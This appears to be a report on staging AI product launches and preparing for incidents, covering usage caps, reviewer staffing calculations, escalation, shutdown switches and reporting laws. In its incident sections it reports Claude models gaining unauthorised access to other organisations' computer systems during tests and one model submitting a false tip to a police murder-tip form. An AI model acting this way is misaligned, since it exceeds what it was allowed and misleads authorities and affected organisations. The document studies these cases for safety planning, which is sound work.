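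OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 in steps. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the first users were 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people, and from April 2022 the company added 1,000 users a week. In July it began inviting a million people from the waiting list, which would have taken 19 years at the earlier rate. It dropped the list in September, when over 1.5 million users were making more than 2 million images a day. OpenAI said that experience with real users had helped it improve its filters and misuse detection, which made the wider release possible. It gave no figures for harmful images, so outsiders can't check how much the waiting list contributed.

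OpenAI gave two explanations for Sora's invitation codes on the same day. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists limited invitations among the safety measures, while *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says the codes were "to make sure you come in with your friends".

Each new Sora 2 account came with four more invite codes, according to 404 Media's *People Are Farming and Selling Sora 2 Invite Codes on eBay*. If everyone had used all four, 1,000 initial users would have invited 4,000 people, who would have invited 16,000, and the fifth round would have added just over a million. Codes that multiply like this slow growth in the first days but don't limit the total number of users. To do that, the company has to issue a fixed number of codes. Within three days of launch, Sora was third in Apple's App Store and had produced a wave of deepfakes, as Newsio's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 is putting safety and censorship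 to the test* (2025) reports. OpenAI later suspended the invitation requirement in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea, according to Tom's Guide's *Sora 2 is now available without an invite*.

Sora 2 also launched first in only the United States and Canada. Starting in a few countries lets a company hire reviewers for one or two languages at a time. It also gives an early measure of demand, which is useful only if the company has time to act on it. Niantic had planned only one day between launching Pokémon GO in Australia and New Zealand and launching it in the United States.

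In January 2025, DeepSeek restricted new sign-ups to people with mainland Chinese phone numbers. It blamed "large-scale malicious attacks", but *DeepSeek limits signups for AI chatbot amid malicious attack claims* (Mathew, 2025) also reports that demand had overwhelmed its services since the weekend. A software executive quoted in Jitterbit's *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns* suspected that the company was avoiding scrutiny from foreign regulators. DeepSeek reopened registration about a week later. Existing users could log in throughout, so the restriction stopped the load from growing without reducing it. A safety team that already has a backlog also needs to limit use by existing users.

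### Limiting requests per user

When OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT in March 2025, it postponed the release to free users and then capped use, citing limited computing power. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "our GPUs are melting", referring to the chips that run the model (Fortune, 2025). He announced a limit of three images a day for free users, according to TechRadar's *‘Our GPUs are melting’* (2025). All free users had access about a week after launch, but Altman warned that other products would be late and the service sometimes slow (NE Herald's *New releases from OpenAI to be delayed, writes Sam Altman on X* (2025)).

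A usage cap chosen to protect chips can still allow more use than reviewers can handle. Reviewing the images users made in the first week would have taken 834 reviewers at the running example's rates. But a cap does limit how many reviewers a given number of users can require. If the example's company allows each user 20 requests a day, twice the average, 1 million users can require at most 167 reviewers at the usual flag rate. Without the cap, a Grok-like surge could require 1,167.

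OpenAI charged DALL-E 2 users for images beyond a free monthly allowance. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, with four images per credit for an ordinary prompt. After the first month, the free credits covered an average of two images a day.

The first Sora product, released in December 2024, was only for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here*, the cheaper plan included up to 50 videos a month and the more expensive one ten times as much. OpenAI didn't directly explain the restriction, but wrote that it was still working to make the technology affordable for everyone. Payment probably also makes it harder for one person to open hundreds of accounts, but it doesn't make a permissive product safe. Limiting Grok's image creation on X to paying users reduced the number of images, while Grok's separate app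 continued to make sexual ones.

### Limiting risky uses

Leaving out a dangerous feature lowers the flag rate without turning anyone away. DALL-E 2's July release rejected uploaded pictures with realistic faces. Sora 2 launched without video uploads and blocked text prompts for videos of public figures. If one feature accounted for half of the running example's flags, leaving it out would let 84 reviewers cover 2 million users instead of 1 million.

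Filters on the remaining features still let some harmful content through. OpenAI tested Sora 2 with thousands of prompts designed to get around its rules, and the final checks blocked 99.7% of unsafe self-harm content and 95.1% of unsafe violent content. At the second rate, about one in 20 unsafe violent videos would get through, and the total would grow as more people tried to make them.

Anthropic combines open and vetted access. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which passes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. Organisations that need the model's full abilities in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic says it restricts access to prevent misuse. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills that help a security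 team find and fix a weakness can also help an attacker exploit it.

Anthropic widened access gradually. In April 2026 it gave an early Mythos model to a limited group of organisations that protect important software, and later added about 150 more. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards to prevent misuse. Separately, it initially included the model in subscribers' plans for only two weeks, because it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict" and was unsure of its computing capacity.

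Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, one of which security professionals now apply for. Individuals can get only the lowest, for defensive work, and must show government photo ID. The middle level, for organisations that test systems by attacking them, allows up to 75 users. The highest covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, allows up to 25 users, and involves the US government in each review. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

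Vetting can also create a backlog. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the lowest level in two days and for the middle level in two weeks, but high demand was delaying middle-level decisions in autumn 2026. If 1% of the running example's users applied and each application took an hour, the 84 reviewers would need 20 days to decide them, doing nothing else. A backlog of applications is less dangerous than a backlog of flags because applicants can't use the restricted abilities while they wait, but this also leaves legitimate defenders without those abilities.

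### A staged release

A staged release opens a product to successively larger groups, with a check before each step. Suppose the company starts with 1% of the people who want the assistant and doubles the share every week. The table shows how many reviewers the company needs if the forecast of 1 million users is right, and how many it needs if the miss ratio is 50.

| Weeks after launch | Share admitted | Reviewers, 1 million want it | Reviewers, 50 million want it |
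|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 42 |
| 1 | 2% | 2 | 84 |
| 2 | 4% | 4 | 167 |
| 3 | 8% | 7 | 334 |
| 4 | 16% | 14 | 667 |
| 5 | 32% | 27 | 1,334 |
| 6 | 64% | 54 | 2,667 |
| 7 | 100% | 84 | 4,167 |

If the forecast is right, everyone has access after seven weeks, and the average person waits a little under six. The company doubles access only if no flag has waited longer than a day for review and the rate of confirmed harm is below a set limit, such as 1 in 10,000 requests.

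Backlog age is a late warning because it rises only after reviewers fall behind. With 50 million people interested, reviewers just keep up in the second week, so the backlog check allows another doubling of users. Flags then arrive twice as fast as reviewers can decide them, and by the end of the third week a new flag waits about seven days. The company can avoid this by also requiring that reviewers are busy less than half the time before each doubling. With that rule, it stops at 1 million users.

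A company gets more warning if it bases its admission steps on the forecast. If it admits 10,000 people in the first week, which is 1% of the forecast, and doubles the total each week, it doesn't reach the most users its team can monitor until the eighth week, however many people are waiting. Meanwhile, the length of the waiting list shows that demand is far above the plan.

The company then has to decide how long to make people wait. Facebook took about five months to double its review staff in 2018, and at that pace, going from 84 reviewers to 4,167 would take more than two years. Few companies would hold back a popular product for that long, so a company would do better to use the wait to change how review works. With the AI reviewer described earlier, the original 84 reviewers could cover about 6 million users.

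### Weaknesses of limiting access

Early users may behave better than later ones. OpenAI chose the first 200 users of DALL-E 2 because it trusted them, so they were a poor guide to what the public would attempt. Picking people at random from the waiting list helps, though people on the list are still unusually keen. Doubling the number of users at each step also limits the surprise, because newcomers are never more than half of the total. If newcomers produce flags at three times the earlier rate, the load quadruples instead of doubling. The company can prepare for this by using less than a quarter of its reviewers' time before each step.

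Weekly checks also can't detect harm that takes months to appear, such as the shooting in Tumbler Ridge eight months after OpenAI closed the suspect's first account. A small group gives little information about rare harm. In the first week, 10,000 users send 700,000 requests. Even if none leads to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 700,000, which would mean about 43 cases a day once everyone has access.

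Limiting access may increase demand. According to Gulf News' *Why OpenAI's Sora invite codes are in high demand*, sellers offered Sora codes for $10 to $45 while the app was at the top of the App Store, although OpenAI banned the trade. It's hard to tell how much of the interest the codes created, since ChatGPT's image feature spread at least as fast without invite codes. Extra demand adds no work for reviewers as long as people are still waiting for access. Sora's codes were a problem mainly because people could resell them, so OpenAI no longer knew whom it was admitting. Tying each invitation to a named account would make resale harder.

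Competition is a harder problem, because a company that waits seven weeks may lose users to one that doesn't. In a KQED interview about tools like DALL-E, the digital forensics expert Hany Farid praised OpenAI's caution but doubted that all companies were as thoughtful. Even cautious companies move fast. Anthropic went from considering its Mythos model too dangerous for general release to selling a public version in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

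But the Fable release also suggests a way to limit risk without a long wait. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It sent most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, and its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Researchers with harmless questions got worse answers, but most other users noticed no difference. Anthropic later updated the biology safeguards to cut false alarms substantially. This approach works only if the software can recognise risky requests.

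Limiting the number of users does little about harm that comes from a few of them. Suppose 100 of the example's 1 million users are serious attackers. If the company admits people at random, there is a 37% chance that the first 1% includes none of them, so the first stage could look safe by chance. Attackers also have more reason than most people to buy a code.

Per-account limits are more useful here. In the earlier example of 100 accounts that each sent 10,000 automated requests a day, a cap of 200 a day would cut their total from 1 million requests to 20,000, and their flags from 10,000 to 200. The attackers could respond by opening more accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge suspect did after losing one. Identity checks make that harder but would put off many ordinary users, which is a reason to require them only for the riskiest abilities.

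### Models that anyone can download

None of these instruments works on a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. People who run such a model on their own computers send no requests to its maker, so the maker has nothing to flag and no account to close. According to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*, any developer could build products with DeepSeek's R1 model while the company was restricting sign-ups to its app, because it had released R1 openly. A company that hosts its model can withdraw access completely, as Anthropic did for a time in 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations once the US government approved.

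A developer that plans to publish a model can first offer it on its own servers and go through the same stages. This would show what people try to do with the model, but not how well its safeguards would hold after publication, because people who download the model can remove them. The developer therefore has to base its decision to publish on what the model can do without safeguards.

Open models also weaken the limits on closed ones, since someone a company turns away can download a similar model elsewhere. Keeping a closed model's abilities out of open ones is hard. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 include monitoring for distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's answers, partly because the resulting model could reach the public without safeguards. A cap on access therefore protects most when no open model has the same dangerous abilities.

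## What must be ready for the first serious incident?

Limits on access reduce harmful requests, but some serious cases will still get through, and routine reviewers can't handle those alone. Before launch, a company needs named people who can make decisions at any hour and a tested way to switch off parts of the product. It also needs to know which police forces, child protection bodies and regulators to contact, because the law sets deadlines for some reports.

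Much of the published advice comes from engineers who repair online services. Google's *Managing Incidents* assigns one person to command the response, a second to direct the technical work, a third to handle communication, and a fourth to plan ahead, for example by arranging replacement staff. The commander does any job nobody else has taken, so one person can handle a small incident. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts similar practices from cybersecurity to advanced AI models.

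### Why incident teams are hard to enlarge

Google's *Incident Response* describes a 2017 incident at PagerDuty, which makes software for on-call teams. The incident lasted more than ten hours, and PagerDuty replaced the commander and the engineers every four hours so they could rest. If each person works two four-hour shifts a day, filling four roles around the clock takes 12 people.

Suppose that in the running example one flag in 100,000 becomes an incident of this size and takes two days to resolve. The average number of open incidents is then:

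**open incidents = new incidents per day × days each one lasts**

| Miss ratio | New incidents a day | Open at once, on average | Chance that more than one is open | People working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 26% | 12 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | almost 100% | 120 |

Even in the first row, the company needs all 12 people, although it will have an incident only about every ten days. In the last row, it needs 120. An AI reviewer can handle most of the flags in a surge, but someone senior still has to decide whether to call the police or withdraw a feature.

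Those decisions tend to fall to very few people. About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. This is Wall Street Journal reporting, relayed in the law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Even if a company hires more investigators, it can't quickly add leaders able to make such a decision. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing down in advance who makes which decisions and who takes over if the top people are unavailable.

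Incidents also seem to cluster soon after a launch. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Grok's surge of sexualised images began within days of a new feature. This evidence is weak, because people are more likely to remember launches that went wrong immediately. Serious cases can also arise much later, and OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge suspect's first account two and a half years after it released ChatGPT. A company should therefore have extra people on call in the first weeks and keep a smaller permanent rota afterwards.

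### Detecting an incident

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote on the form, "I may have information regarding this case." Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

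The police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip, including the time Anthropic took to notice it and then report it. The spam filter prevented any harm, but if the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent those weeks on a false lead.

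Anthropic was also slow to find several more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest of the incidents it initially disclosed happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

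The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some that it should have included. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At 3 minutes per transcript, the running example's 84 reviewers would have needed two and a half years to read the 9.2 million.

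These incidents show that a company should keep searchable records of everything its models do, including in tests, and should build the search tools before it needs them. It also needs a contact address that someone monitors at all hours, because the first warning may come from a journalist, a police officer or a rival. The incidents all happened in Anthropic's own tests or internal work, so they don't show how quickly Anthropic detects misuse by customers.

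### Deciding how serious it is

Google describes a team that declares an incident if it needs help from a second team, customers can see the problem, or an hour of concentrated work hasn't solved it. The team would rather declare an incident too early and close it quickly than organise a response hours into a growing problem.

These tests suit outages better than safety cases. A reviewer could read a conversation about a planned attack, close the account within minutes and meet none of the three conditions. A safety team therefore needs severity levels based on possible harm. The company in the running example could use levels like these:

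| Level | Example | Who decides | Time to first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A credible threat to someone's life | Senior person on call | 15 minutes |
| 2 | A way around the safeguards is spreading online | Incident commander | 1 hour |
| 3 | A few accounts cooperating on fraud | Head of the review team | Same day |

The hard part is defining words like "credible". After closing the Tumbler Ridge account, OpenAI relaxed its requirement of "credible and imminent planning", because a user may be dangerous without discussing an attack's target, means and timing in the chat. O'Leary wrote on 26 February 2026 that OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the new criteria "several months ago", and Global News also describes the change as already made. The change therefore came before the shooting on 10 February, although OpenAI emphasised the new criteria in its response.

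Flexible criteria for alerting the police will produce more reports about users who weren't planning anything, and each report exposes a private conversation. Strict criteria can miss someone who goes on to kill. After one such case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police, according to the German broadcaster DW. A company is more likely to find a reasonable balance if it discusses sample cases with police and mental health experts before launch than if it leaves a reviewer to work it out at night.

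### Containing the harm

Software has to stop some harms without waiting for a person. If a model explains how to make a dangerous pathogen, the company can't take the information back once the user has it, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend blocking such answers automatically. For slower harms, they list five kinds of restriction: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. A company can combine these, for example by keeping access for hospitals and emergency services while moving everyone else back to an earlier model.

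Someone has to build and test these switches before launch. Google describes an outage in which European customers couldn't create new computing clusters. An engineer received the first alert at 6:41 a.m., and the team found the likely cause at 9:56. The outage lasted until 12:11 p.m. because the engineers first tried to build a specific fix. Google estimates that returning all the relevant software to an earlier version would have ended it by 10 a.m., but the team had no tool for doing so. Eventually 41 people joined the discussion, including on-call staff from six teams.

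An AI company can go back to an earlier model only if it has kept enough computing power available to run that model for everyone, and only if its safeguards work with it. The monitoring may also depend on the model that the company wants to switch off, since some companies use versions of their own models as classifiers and reviewers. The team that maintains Google Docs avoids a similar problem by keeping its incident notes in a different product, in case Docs is what is broken.

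The company also has to decide who may use the switches. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and to Amazon, whose customer support staff can withdraw a product from sale after reports of defects. Letting every reviewer shut down a chat assistant would probably cause needless interruptions. It is much less risky to let the person on call disable a single feature for a few hours, until a senior colleague has looked at the case. During the Grok surge, X took two weeks to make a change like this for all its users.

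Shutting a product down is easiest when it is new. Tay and Galactica had few customers who depended on them, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more reluctant to shut down a model once other businesses have built it into their services. They recommend contracts that allow the developer to restrict access, and agreed fallbacks such as older software or human operators. Both are easier to arrange before customers sign up.

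Restrictions can also apply inside the company. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the Philadelphia tip and similar cases.

### Telling the people who need to know

O'Leary's letter shows that OpenAI did not promise to set up direct contacts with Canadian police until after the shooting, when Canadian ministers asked for them. A company can't know in advance where most of its users will be, so a contact list that covers only the launch countries may be inadequate within a week. The company should at least know whom to call in every country where it accepts sign-ups.

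Child protection reports need a different arrangement because there are so many of them. American law requires online services that learn of child abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline. OpenAI averaged more than 400 reports a day in the first half of 2025. A company reporting at that volume needs a software connection to the CyberTipline, which it should test before launch, and staff who can answer investigators' questions.

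Google advises preparing lists of people to contact and two or three message templates, because it is hard to write well under extreme stress. Companies must also decide what to leave out of public statements. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the company notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House, but didn't name the organisations publicly because that could expose weaknesses in their systems.

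Several laws now set deadlines for these tasks or require companies to have the staff for them.

| Rule | Main duty | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request | Platforms that mainly host users' content |
| California's SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developers of the largest AI models |
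| Ofcom's illegal content codes | Have enough moderation capacity to meet the service's own targets | Large or riskier services where users share content |
| EU Digital Services Act | Promptly report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Services that store users' content |
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |

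The 48-hour rule has applied to platforms since May 2026, and it can be turned into a staffing number. Suppose a platform receives 5,000 removal requests a day and each takes 10 minutes:

**5,000 × 10 minutes = 833 hours a day**

**833 hours ÷ 6 productive hours ≈ 139 reviewers**

The 48 hours include weekends, so the platform needs these people seven days a week, which takes about 195 on the payroll. If requests double to 10,000 a day, the backlog grows by 5,000 a day. Requests that arrive after the second day will then miss the deadline if reviewers take them in order. The platform could remove images first and check the requests later, since the law protects removals made in good faith. That would meet the deadline, but people could easily use false requests to get lawful pictures taken down.

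SB 53's 15-day deadline, by contrast, starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that takes three months to notice one hasn't missed it. The law also covers only a narrow set of events, such as a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury. The false tip in Philadelphia would almost certainly not have counted.

The British codes come closest to regulating capacity. They recommend that companies consider how much external events could suddenly increase the need for moderation, and which languages their British users speak. They don't set a number of reviewers, so each company has to calculate its own and be ready to defend it.

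The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints, rather than leave them entirely to software. Its rule on threats to life applies when a service suspects a crime, a lower bar than "credible and imminent" planning. It is less clear how far either rule covers private conversations with a chat assistant.

Under the EU AI Act, a voluntary code of practice gives developers of the most capable models between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for systems used for purposes such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement doesn't cover the incident reports that developers of general-purpose models must make.

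### Repairing the cause

A team can stop an incident without fixing its cause. On 22 May 2017 a Google developer noticed that new software for the company's smart speaker was fetching data 48 times a day instead of once. He stopped the release, which had reached 25% of users. His colleagues wrongly blamed a known bug, raised the limit on data requests and resumed the release. When it reached everyone on Saturday 3 June, many of the developers were off work, and half of users' requests failed that weekend. The team never formally declared an incident.

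A company that opens an AI product in stages might pause at 25% of users because of a spike in harmful answers, block the most obvious requests and then continue too soon. It should be able to explain the spike before it admits more people, and it should avoid expanding on a Friday.

The video-calling service Zoom grew from about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, when the pandemic sent people home. Zoom had built the service mainly for businesses with their own IT departments, but schools and families were now using it. Strangers entered meetings and showed pornography or shouted abuse. On 1 April, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced a 90-day halt on new features so that the company's engineers could work on safety and privacy.

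Zoom's quickest fix, turning on meeting passwords and waiting rooms by default for many users, took only days because both features already existed. The rest of the work took months. A developer can prepare for a surge by building stricter settings before launch, even if it doesn't plan to use them straight away. Halting new features also frees engineers who already know the product, which helps when there is no time to hire.

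### Reviewing what happened

After an incident, Google advises teams to write an honest account, share it across the organisation and agree deadlines for the corrections. The cluster outage alone produced 28 tasks. Without deadlines, teams are likely to put new features ahead of such tasks in the weeks after a successful launch.

The Tumbler Ridge case suggests another task, which is to recheck rejected cases when the referral criteria change. OpenAI changed its criteria months before the shooting, and says the new ones covered the case it had decided not to refer. But it contacted the police only after the attack, so it apparently hadn't rechecked that case. Suppose a company refers 200 cases a quarter and rejects ten borderline ones for each referral. After two quarters, it has 4,000 rejected cases. At half an hour each, ten investigators could recheck them all in about 33 working days,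 and could get through the most worrying ones sooner by starting with those.

Teams also have to practise. Google warns that people quickly lose incident management skills they don't use. In the running example, three people share the commander's role, so each would lead a large incident only about once a month if uptake matches the forecast. PagerDuty runs a drill every week and usually puts a trainee in command. Before launch, an AI company could give its team the facts of a real case, such as the Tumbler Ridge account, on a Sunday night. It could time how long the team takes to reach someone with the authority to decide, and how long that person takes to reach the right police force.
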